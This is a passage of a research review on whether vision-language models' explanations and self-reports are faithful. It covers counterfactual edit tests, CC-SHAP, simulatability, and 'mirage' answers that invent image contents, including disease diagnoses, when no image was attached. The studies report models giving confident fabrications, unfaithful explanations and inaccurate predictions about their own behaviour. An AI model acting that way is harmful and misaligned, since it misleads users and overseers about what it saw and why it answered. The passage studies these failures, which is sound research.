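People may also need a conversation to make sense of an explanation they already have. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) studied this with saliency maps for image classifiers. They asked 120 people with no background in explanation research to decide which of three classifiers would be the most accurate on new images. All three had given the same label to each example image, so participants could only use the saliency maps to tell them apart. The classifiers' real accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%.

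Half the participants then discussed a heatmap in a text chat, while the other half spent 15 minutes reading about it. Afterwards, everyone repeated the task. Some had heatmaps from LIME and others from Grad-CAM.

| Heatmap method | Activity | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | Conversation | 82% | 92% |
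| Grad-CAM | Reading | 81% | 79% |

The participants believed they were chatting with an automatic system, but experts in machine learning wrote all the replies. The study therefore shows what a knowledgeable person, rather than a model, can achieve in a conversation. It also does not show whether the back-and-forth mattered or only the additional information, because the readers had no access to the experts' answers. A third group that read a list of common questions with expert answers would have helped to separate the two.

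The researchers also picked images for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible heatmaps, such as ones that covered an animal's head and body rather than the background. This was reasonable for testing whether people could read the maps, but a participant who learned that a sensible map indicates a good classifier could misjudge classifiers elsewhere, since a map can look sensible without being faithful. Trust in the heatmap methods rose by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after the conversations, but the experiment did not test whether that trust was justified.

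A follow-up, *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replaced the human expert with a VLM. The researchers started with LLaVA-1.5, an open model, and had it generate 2,000 conversations about heatmaps. A separate network removed replies it classified as false, and the researchers trained the VLM on the rest. They repeated this cycle five times. The resulting system, EMCEE, talked with 20 people, while 20 others talked with the original LLaVA-1.5 and 20 read on their own. The study also added heatmaps from two more methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The table shows participants' correct choices of classifier before and after the conversation or reading.

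| Heatmap method | Reading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36% → 32% | 36% → 44% | 36% → 52% |
| Grad-CAM | 80% → 84% | 76% → 84% | 80% → 92% |
| Integrated Gradients | 20% → 24% | 24% → 28% | 20% → 44% |
| SHAP | 44% → 48% | 48% → 60% | 48% → 80% |

For LIME and Grad-CAM, the gains with EMCEE are close to those with human experts. But each entry covers only 25 choices, five from each of five people, so a single choice shifts it by four points. The consistent direction across the four methods is more convincing than any one figure.

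Annotators judged 80% to 87% of a sample of EMCEE's replies to be factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70% to 77% for LLaVA-1.5. Users who ask basic questions, such as what a deep learning model is, are unlikely to notice which replies are wrong. Their trust in the heatmap methods still rose by 0.65 to 1.1 points.

EMCEE's prompt describes the classifier and the heatmap method and includes an example explanation, but EMCEE cannot run the classifier. The prompt has enough information for EMCEE to explain what the colours in a heatmap mean. One participant, however, asked how the classifier should label an image if distinctive parts of the animal were hidden. EMCEE could generate a plausible reply, but checking it would require covering those parts and running the classifier.

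### Conversations that run the model

Several systems do run the model before they reply, but researchers have tested the ones below on tabular data, not images. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model only to translate the user's question into a formal query. A program runs the query on the model under study and inserts the result into a prepared sentence. For example, a user can ask how a diabetes model's predictions for patients over 30 would change if their body mass index were ten points higher. The program adds ten to each patient's index, reruns the model, and reports that the share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

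An answer obtained this way can't be a fluent guess about the model's behaviour, but it can answer the wrong question if the user's words were mistranslated. The best translator produced exactly the right query for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset. The prepared sentences repeat the query's conditions, such as "age greater than 30", so the user has a chance to notice a mistake.

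In a study with 45 healthcare workers, 91.8% of the answers they gave using TalkToModel were correct, compared with 66.1% using a dashboard of charts and menus. They also answered about twice as fast with TalkToModel. The questions were about facts, such as which of two features mattered more for a prediction, so the study shows that people found the computed results more easily, but not that they made better decisions with them.

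*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) examined how explanations affect people's decisions and found a serious drawback. Its 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, then could change their answers after seeing advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. Some participants received only the advice, while others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a chat with fixed options, or a free conversation with an agent based on GPT-4. The agent ran established explanation methods on the model and put the results into words.

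He et al. measured how often people kept their own answer when they had been right and the model was wrong. On average, they did so 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 agent. Over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, was therefore highest with the agent, which offered the most flexible conversation. Participants who used the agent also had a less accurate idea of which features mattered to the model than those who used the other explanation interfaces. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

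Part of the trouble may be that an explanation doesn't show its own limits. In *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), nine people without machine-learning training interpreted explanations of credit scores. One explanation was a set of curves showing how the score would change if a single feature changed. All nine used the curves to judge which feature had mattered most for the current score, which the curves can't show. Such misreadings often persisted when an ordinary chatbot answered questions by supplying a more suitable explanation, because it didn't point out what was wrong with the original inference.

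The researchers then built a chatbot that checks whether the current explanation can answer each question. If it can't, the chatbot gives the reason and provides a different explanation that can. They tested it with 316 people. About a third saw only the explanations for some example cases, while the rest could also question either the full chatbot or a version that only stated the explanations' limits. Everyone then answered questions about new cases without a chatbot.

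| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot states the limits only | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of each feature | 49.3% correct | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curves for changes in a feature | 40.1% correct | 49.2% | 72.0% |

For six of the ten questions, the correct response was that the explanation couldn't provide the answer, so a general tendency to choose that response would raise the score. But people who had used the full chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so caution alone doesn't account for their higher scores. The online study had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so the evidence against ordinary conversation comes from the nine interviews.

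The same approach could apply to heatmaps. If a user asked whether the colour of the cardinal's crest mattered, the chatbot would reply that a heatmap highlighting the head can't show this, then recolour the crest and run the classifier again.

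## Does the answer depend on the evidence the explanation cites?

Recolouring a cardinal's crest and running the model again tests only one explanation of one photograph. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* and applied it to six VLMs. In roughly half the tests, the model's new answer or explanation didn't fit the edited picture. Failing is good evidence of a problem, but passing is less conclusive than it may seem.

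### Editing the cited evidence

In Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT), a VLM answers a question about an image and then, in the same conversation, explains its answer. A language model picks up to two visual concepts that the explanation cites as evidence, such as the oval shape of a ball, and writes an editing instruction for each. An image editor alters the concept, and the VLM receives the original question with the edited image.

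In one test, the VLM cited the strings of a racket as evidence for its answer. When the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like that of a paddle, the VLM gave the same answer and cited the strings again. When the editor turned a rugby ball into a round football, the VLM still answered "rugby" and still mentioned an oval ball. But when the editor gave a "domestic shorthair" cat the dark face and ears of a Siamese, the VLM changed both its answer and its explanation.

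The test is fair only if the editor changes the intended object and leaves the rest of the picture alone. To check this, EDCT uses two further models to find the object and trace its outline. It accepts an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. It retries each failed edit once, which succeeds about a fifth of the time, and drops the rest. The 30% limit is loose, but two people who checked 128 edits agreed with this automatic check in 90% and 95% of cases.

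### When the answer may stay the same

An edit doesn't have to change the answer. Suppose a VLM identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and the editor removes the headlights. "Car" is still the right answer, because the tyres and windscreen are enough to identify it, but the new explanation must not cite the headlights.

A language model acts as the judge and gives two marks for each edit, both either 0 or 1. Answer consistency, A, is 1 if the new answer fits the edited image. Explanation consistency, E, is 1 if the new explanation relies only on evidence that the edited image still contains. The score for an explanation that cites k concepts is the average of the products:

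score = (A₁E₁ + … + A_k E_k) ÷ k

Suppose the test removes the headlights from an image of a car, then removes the tyres from the edited image. After the first edit, the VLM answers "car" and cites the tyres and windscreen, so A₁E₁ = 1 × 1 = 1. After the second, it again answers "car", which the windscreen and body still support, but it cites the missing tyres, so A₂E₂ = 1 × 0 = 0. The overall score is (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Because A and E are multiplied, a correct answer scores 0 if the reason is wrong.

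In their 2025 version of the method, Ding and colleagues applied a stricter test, in which altering a concept that the explanation cited as decisive had to change the output in a predictable way. This test can reject an accurate explanation when the picture contains more evidence than the model needs.

The newer criterion solves this problem, but an explanation can pass it while citing evidence the model never used. If the VLM had identified the car from the road beneath it, removing the headlights would leave the answer unchanged. The VLM could then cite the windscreen and pass, although it had used neither the headlights nor the windscreen. When the answer stays the same, a pass shows only that the new answer and explanation fit the new picture. Edits that ought to change the answer, as with the Siamese cat, are the most informative.

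### How six models scored

Of the benchmark's 300 tests, 160 use everyday scenes and questions that require general knowledge, 80 use driving scenes, and 60 concern the positions and orientations of objects.

| Model | Answer consistency, first edit | Explanation consistency, first edit | Overall score | Score on spatial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
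| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

All six models did worse on explanations than on answers. Sometimes a VLM updated its answer but still cited evidence that the editor had removed. Spatial questions were the hardest for all of them.

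These figures don't give the failure rate for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions likely to produce descriptive explanations and to be sensitive to edits. Comparisons between models are also rough because the edits depend on each VLM's own explanations, so a model that cites large, obvious objects may get easier tests. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

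The score also depends on the choice of judge. In the main results, the language model Qwen3-235B both extracted the concepts and judged the replies. When GPT-5.2 did both instead, the score for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.60 to 0.54. Changing the image editor moved it by only about 0.01. In the 2025 version, which had 120 tests, changing the judge lowered the same VLM's score from 0.67 to 0.56. Five runs of the newer benchmark with the same settings had a standard deviation of 0.04. A gap of a few hundredths between two models therefore means little, but the finding that Gemini 2.5 Flash often fails holds with either judge.

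Ding and colleagues also had two people score 100 of the edits by the same criteria. The two agreed on 88, and the automatic judge's score matched theirs on 83 of those. So the judge applies the criteria much as people do, but this agreement can't show whether the criteria capture faithfulness.

In a small follow-up, the researchers tried training on edited images. They edited 48 driving scenes, each paired with a question about how many axles a certain vehicle had. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly for 69.0% of the original images but only 34.5% of the edited ones. (Neither percentage is possible with 48 images, so the researchers probably measured accuracy on a subset.) The starting loss was 0.71 on the edited images and 0.18 on the originals, so the edited images gave the model more to learn from.

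During fine-tuning, the model's attention became more concentrated on the axles in the example images. But the researchers didn't measure its EDCT score afterwards, so it is unknown whether the training made its explanations more consistent with the evidence.

### The text-only tests behind the method

EDCT builds on *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023), which studied text-only models. One of its tests inserts words into the input until the model's output changes. If the new explanation mentions none of the inserted words, the test counts it as unfaithful.

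For example, a model had to classify whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second was "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neither", because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer changed to "contradiction". This is sensible because the man's suit is black, but the model's explanation was that a man is not a tall person. It did not mention "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

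Atanasova and colleagues used a trained network to suggest insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. Depending on the model, they found an unfaithful explanation of this kind for up to 37%, 52% and 59% of the examples in three datasets. They warn against reading these as overall rates of unfaithfulness, since trying more insertions would find more failures. An inserted word might also shift the model's focus to other words, in which case an explanation could be accurate without mentioning the inserted word. They assumed that this was rare but didn't test it. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, from 2025, applies the method with 20 insertions per example.

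Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs from the explanations. If the stated reasons are sufficient, a model that receives only those reasons should give the same answer. In one case, the model predicted that a sentence about people having a chat before going into work didn't follow from a description of people talking outside a building. Its explanation was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. But when given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the model predicted that the second followed from the first, contradicting its explanation. On a commonsense task, up to 40% of explanations failed this test.

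The insertion test can expose a cause that an explanation leaves out, while EDCT edits only what the explanation mentions. If a VLM answers "cardinal" because of a feeder but its explanation cites the crest, EDCT will recolour the crest and leave the feeder unchanged. The VLM may then answer "cardinal" again and cite the bird's red body, and the judge could accept that explanation. An insertion test for images would add a feeder to photographs of other birds and check whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the feeder. To design this test, someone would first have to suspect that the feeder affects the answer.

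### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

CC-SHAP, a measure that Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in 2023, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. It involves no edits designed to change the answer. Ambsdorf had made similar comparisons in earlier systems, as had Wiegreffe and colleagues.

The contributions are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a reward fairly among players. Here the players are pieces of the input, such as words and image patches. The method hides various combinations of pieces and records how much more probable a generated word becomes when a given piece is visible. The piece's Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes, and it is negative if the piece makes the word less probable. Sixty pieces allow about 10¹⁸ combinations, so the method samples 121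 of them.

CC-SHAP then rescales the values for each generated word so that their sizes add up to one, and averages them over all the words in the answer. It does the same for the explanation. If aⱼ is the contribution of piece j to the answer and eⱼ is its contribution to the explanation, the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼeⱼ ÷ (√Σ aⱼ² × √Σ eⱼ²)

A score of 1 means that the two lists have the same proportions, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that they are exact opposites. Suppose a VLM answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana and explains that the peel is yellow. With only three pieces of input, the contributions might be:

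| Piece of input | Contribution to the answer | Contribution to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The word "colour" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The word "banana" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The image of the peel | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The numerator is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.24. The denominator is √0.66 × √0.54, or about 0.60, so the score is about 0.40. If the word "banana" had made the explanation less probable, with a contribution of −0.2, the score would be about −0.13. The same numbers also show how much each kind of input mattered, with text accounting for 90% of the contributions to the answer but 30% of those to the explanation.

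Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, applied CC-SHAP to four open VLMs with about 7 billion weights each. The version published in 2025 gives these results for 100 VQA questions, with explanations that the models generated after answering:

| Model | Correct answers | Text's share in the answer | Text's share in the explanation | CC-SHAP |
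|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% | 0.12 |
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% | 0.22 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% | 0.43 |

The image's contribution was only 3% to 15% for the answers but 16% to 37% for the explanations. A model that answers mainly from a language prior and then describes the picture to justify its answer would produce this pattern. When the models had to choose which of two captions fitted an image, the average score was slightly negative for three of them and 0.12 for mPLUG-Owl3. When they wrote their reasoning before answering VQA questions, the scores ranged from −0.09 to 0.34, so putting the reasoning first did not generally improve them.

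Hiding the question makes the right answer improbable even when the model uses the image carefully, so a high share for text doesn't mean that the model ignored the image. Explanations usually mention more visual detail than one-word answers, so some extra reliance on the image is natural. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that nobody can say exactly how large the contributions ought to be. The score also depends on whether the individual words and patches match, so it can be low even when the shares are similar. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna used text and image in nearly the same proportions for its answer and its explanation, but it scored only 0.12.

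CC-SHAP has a practical advantage for free-form answers because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. In one edit-based test, researchers asked BakLLaVA where a horse was. It answered "on the sidewalk", then "city intersection" after they inserted a phrase. It is hard to say whether the answer changed or only the wording.

The difficulty can make the results of edit-based tests meaningless. One such test adds a mistake to a model's chain of thought and counts a changed answer as a success, because the change suggests that the model used the reasoning. The three models tested this way scored 100% on the VQA questions. Another test rewords the chain of thought without changing its meaning and counts a changed answer as a failure. All three models scored 0% on it. The most likely reason for both results is that the wording of the answers almost always changed.

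CC-SHAP's main weakness is that it does not account for what the explanation means. "Because the peel is yellow" and "because the peel is green" could draw on the same words and image patches and get the same score. It is also slow, taking 7 to 25 minutes per example on the researchers' hardware, compared with about 1.5 to 7 minutes for the other tests.

### Are these tests of faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that edit-based tests measure only self-consistency, and they apply the same objection to CC-SHAP. They compare such testing to a police interrogation, in which a suspect whose story stays consistent may be telling the truth or may not yet have been asked the right question.

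The tests also disagree with one another. For one language model on one dataset, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test, so no single score should be treated as a model's level of faithfulness. The tests could still be useful despite disagreeing, because an explanation can be accurate in one respect and wrong in another. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) evaluated such tests using language models whose stored knowledge the researchers had altered, and found shortcomings in existing ones.

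Others think consistency is the right goal. *Self-CTRL* (2026) treats faithful self-explanation as agreement between a model's description of its behaviour and what it actually does in a separate conversation. For example, a language model's statement that it refuses a certain kind of request is useful only if it predicts how the model responds to such requests. This is a sensible standard for someone who wants to know what a model will do, but it isn't enough to establish whether the model will behave the same way in untested situations, since that may depend on the mechanism behind its behaviour.

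Ding and colleagues treat a failure on their test as behavioural evidence of a faithfulness gap, but they take a pass to mean only that the edits they tried revealed no inconsistency.

Even a failure can have more than one possible cause. In the racket example, the VLM may have relied on an expectation that rackets have strings, or its visual encoder may have registered strings that weren't there. In the second case, "because of the strings" would misdescribe the picture but accurately describe what the model relied on, as in the explanation that cited a feeder where the picture showed a lantern. Asking in a new conversation what the racket's surface is made of would help distinguish these causes. If the VLM answered "solid", misperception would be less likely.

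Chance can also produce a failure. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that language models can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run is weak evidence. A simple control is to ask about the unedited image several times. If the answer varies, a change after an edit is little evidence that the edit caused it. Removing or restoring the whole image avoids editing flaws, but it can't test a claim about one feature, such as the strings.

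### Do explanations help to predict the model?

The tests so far detect inconsistencies. Mayne and colleagues instead looked for useful information, using a simulatability score that measures how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions. They argue that tests based on misleading hints become uninformative as models learn to ignore the hints. Prediction-based tests avoid this problem, since even a very capable model should change its answer when the relevant facts change.

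The study used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. A pair might be two patients who differ only in age. The model under test predicts whether the first patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Five other language models then predict its answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Both cases in a pair come from real data and differ in at most two features, which avoids the odd combinations that random insertions can create.

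For all 18 models tested, the explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Across topics, the benefit ranged from 6% of the possible improvement for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

One moral dilemma shows how an explanation can mislead. A car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the two groups were swapped, it chose to swerve, killing the men again.

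Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have achieved only 78% of the possible improvement. The actual predictions achieved 36%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

The models' own explanations helped observers slightly more than other models' explanations of the same answers. Averaged within each of five model families, the models' own explanations achieved 30% to 36% of the possible improvement, while other models' explanations achieved 28% to 33%. The advantage appeared in every family and ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Explanations from a model with no access to the first one's internal state therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

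On average, self-explanations made observers' predictions more accurate, which counts against dismissing them as mere stories. But the result doesn't resolve Parcalabescu and Frank's objection, because an explanation can help observers predict behaviour well and still describe the wrong mechanism. For example, Claude's account of carrying the 1 would let an observer predict its sums perfectly, even though Claude doesn't add that way.

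Mayne and colleagues tested this on text, not images. Their seven main datasets were structured records converted into text, and an additional experiment used written questions about social bias. In other studies, people have predicted the answers of VQA models, but those studies don't compare a model's own explanations with another model's. An image version could use pairs of real photographs, such as a cardinal at a feeder and another cardinal on a branch. Pairs that differ in only one or two ways would be hard to find, because real photographs usually differ in many.

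## Can a model report what it saw, what swayed it and what rule it followed?

Besides editing the evidence that an explanation cites, researchers can ask a VLM what an image shows, whether a missing input would change its answer, what influenced its reasoning or what rule it applies. They can then check each self-report with an experiment. VLMs often get these reports wrong, and many of the wrong ones describe what would usually be true or reasonable, regardless of what happened in that case.

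### Describing images that are missing

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs questions about images without attaching any images. Their 200 questions cover 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to street scenes. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered that it was a Texas plate with the number BYR 3342. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed structures typical of the tissue it had named.

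Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage, meaning that it treats a missing input as present. They use "hallucination" for false details added to an input that exists. They had GPT-5 check each answer and counted it as a mirage if it neither expressed uncertainty nor mentioned a missing image. All the models they tested gave mirages over 60% of the time on average. Strictly, this measures how often a model failed to signal the problem, since the one-word answer "kidney" would count even though it describes nothing.

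The rate depended on the wording of the request. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised it to between 90% and 100% for most models. Consumer chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than the interfaces developers use, but stating that the message had one attachment raised their rates to similar levels.

A failed upload could therefore have serious consequences. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without providing the images. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and the common ones included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

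Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found much the same in 14 VLMs, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. They paired each question in turn with the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, and a black image. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered between 76% and 100% of the questions that came with a wrong or black image (57.3% to 75.0% of all inputs). When the prompt also asked whether the image was relevant, the more capable models caught many of the mismatches, while the weaker ones still accepted most images. Some VLMs can evidently detect a mismatch but don't mention it unless asked.

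### Does a model that can answer without the image ignore it?

Asadi and colleagues also ran four VLMs on six standard benchmarks with the images removed, and calculated a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, GPT-5.1 answered 48% of questions correctly without images (829 of 1,730) and 76% with them, so its mirage score was 0.48 ÷ 0.76, or 63%. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images.

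The mirage score does not correct for random guessing. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images, so guessing would get half of them right. A model that scored 70% with images would have a mirage score of 71% even if it guessed at random without them. On MMMU-Pro, though, guessing among four options would score only 25%, so GPT-5.1's 48% must come largely from the text.

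A model can learn to write convincing descriptions of X-ray findings without ever processing an X-ray. Researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On ReXVQA's held-out test questions, it outscored every VLM in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Because the model had practised on questions from the same source, the result is better evidence of patterns in the benchmark than of skill in radiology.

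When answering questions without their images, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested if the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when asked to guess. That is possible, but the new prompt also asked for a written reason, which could itself have affected accuracy. A prompt that mentioned the missing image without asking for a guess or a reason would be a better test.

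These results don't show that VLMs ignore images, because a model that can guess an answer from the question may still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues say they are not claiming that models never use images, and their own results show that models do. They removed every MMMU-Pro question that any of three VLMs had answered correctly without its image, which left 428 questions. With images, the three models scored 67% to 73% on these, far above chance. After the same procedure on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, the models scored only 15% to 23% on the remaining questions even with images, about as well as random guessing among five options. How much a VLM gains from the image thus varies greatly with the subject.

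Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages in a model's internal activity while it had an image. Nobody can tell from a single answer whether the image contributed to it, so they used the model's response without the image as a proxy. They labelled the original answer "mirage-like" if the model repeated it in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model responded that it could not answer.

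They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a model's internal activations. A probe might succeed just by detecting the question's topic, so they trained it on rewordings of one question about one image, only some of which led to mirage-like answers. On radiology questions, the probe was 75% accurate for one VLM and 72% for another, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier given only the text of the answers was 62% and 59% accurate. On two other benchmarks, the probe's advantage over the text classifier ranged from 1 to 12 percentage points.

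So the activations carry some information about the label beyond the wording of the answer. But the label doesn't reliably show whether the image mattered. If a model guesses "pneumonia" without an X-ray and repeats it with one, the X-ray may have confirmed the guess. Another type of probe reached 97%, but it used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and the researchers had assigned the labels by comparing the answers in much the same way.

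Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. The model either answers from the text alone or builds an internal representation of a nonexistent image and answers from that. They offer this as a hypothesis because they didn't alter the activations to see whether the answers changed.

### Why training encourages false reports

Language priors offer a simple explanation for mirages. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, make the argument precise by comparing the best possible model with the best model that ignores images. The difference between their average training losses is

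loss without the image − loss with the image = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose 95% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow and the rest are green. A model that uses the image can always be right, with a loss of zero. One that ignores it does best by giving "yellow" a probability of 95% every time, and its average loss is

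−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

If half the bananas were green, ignoring the image would add a full bit to the training loss. The stronger the language prior, the less a model gains in training by using the image.

The second part of the argument is that ordinary training pairs every question with the right image, so no example teaches the model to reply that the picture is blank or shows something else. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the image that usually accompanies such a question. This would also explain why the medical mirages include so many diseases, because people tend to collect medical images that show something wrong.

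The training method they propose includes the missing cases. Its main stage pairs each question with its proper image and with three unsuitable ones: a blank, a wrong image from the same field and one from another field. The model learns to decline when the image is unsuitable. Across ten VLMs, some trained more than once, the rate of mirages on unsuitable images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. General refusal training did not have this effect, which supports the view that the missing cases were a large part of the problem.

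Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images from the same field, such as someone else's chest X-ray. The method also made models decline to answer some questions that had the right image. In four training runs of one VLM, this happened for 3.5% to 25% of valid images.

### Predicting the effect of a missing input

A VLM may detect that an input is missing and still incorrectly estimate how much it matters. Javadov and colleagues tested this by withholding one of two inputs and asking each model what it would answer with both. They then supplied both inputs and compared the model's actual answer with its prediction.

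One task was to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. Here is an invented example in which the model at first has only the summary:

| Film | Answer from the summary | Predicted answer with the poster | Actual answer with the poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drama | Drama | Drama, romance |
| 2 | Comedy | Comedy | Comedy |
| 3 | Crime | Crime, thriller | Crime |
| 4 | Horror | Horror | Horror, mystery |

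The model predicts a new answer for one film out of four, so its predicted change is 25%. The poster actually changes the answers for two other films, so the actual change is 50% and the gap is 25 percentage points. Even if the two rates were equal, the model could still have predicted changes for the wrong films.

The study tested ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four tasks. Besides the film task, two tasks used text and images that carried the same information. Models had to classify a mathematical function as even, odd or neither from its formula or its graph, and find the maximum flow through a network from a table of numbers or a drawing. The last task had questions about driving scenes, with the views from six cameras split into two sets. Each model also had to state whether its input was sufficient.

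| Task | Predicted change (median) | Actual change (median) | Share of changed answers where the model had called its input insufficient (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Type of function | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Maximum flow | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

Withholding each of the two inputs in turn from ten models on four tasks gives 80 settings. Answers changed more than predicted in 78 of them and did not change at all in the other two.

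Javadov and colleagues describe the models' statements of insufficiency as precise but rare. This is fair for driving scenes, where in the median setting every such statement preceded a changed answer. The precision is less impressive for films. The answer changed in 77.6% of the film cases that a model had marked as insufficient, but 70.1% of all film answers changed, so marking cases at random would have been almost as precise.

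The film figures need further caution because the genre lists were unstable. Adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change, although a looser rule lowered the median only to 62.9%. A bigger concern is that asking for the self-report altered the answers. For the eight open models, switching between a plain prompt and the self-report prompt, with the same summary or poster, changed 59.8% of the genre lists. Supplying the missing input while keeping the plain prompt changed 60.6%. Much of the effect that the models failed to predict may therefore be a general sensitivity to any change in the input, rather than a response to what the poster showed. Testing with a blank or unrelated poster would help to separate the two. The predictions were wrong in either case, but a model that underestimates how unstable its answers are has a different fault from one that underestimates the value of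 a poster.

The wording of the question also affected the predictions. The standard prompt included a sentence saying that models were expected to repeat their answer whenever the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this sentence for two of the larger open models, the median predicted change for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. The actual change was 68.8%, so the sentence accounted for a good part of the gap but not all. Across the four alternative wordings they tried, the actual change still exceeded the predicted change in 52 of 64 comparisons. Testing a single wording therefore seems insufficient to measure how well a model can predict itself. Letting two small models reason before answering barely changed the gap.

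The models made related mistakes about answers they had already given with both inputs. On the flow problems, their statements implied 88.3% of the time that the table or the drawing alone would have led to the same answer. This was true only 54.6% of the time, largely because most of the models were much worse at reading drawings than tables. The table and the drawing contain the same information, so these statements correctly describe the problem even when they are wrong about how the model would have answered.

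The results on driving questions support the same conclusion. Annotators had marked which camera showed the evidence needed for each answer. When a model's statements singled out one set of cameras, that set included the evidence 97.3% of the time. When the researchers instead identified the decisive set from the model's behaviour, it included the evidence 86.9% of the time. The models' reports thus matched the relevant evidence better than their behaviour did, as one would expect if the reports describe which evidence ought to matter. The reports could help locate evidence in a scene even where they are unreliable about what influenced the model.

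### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

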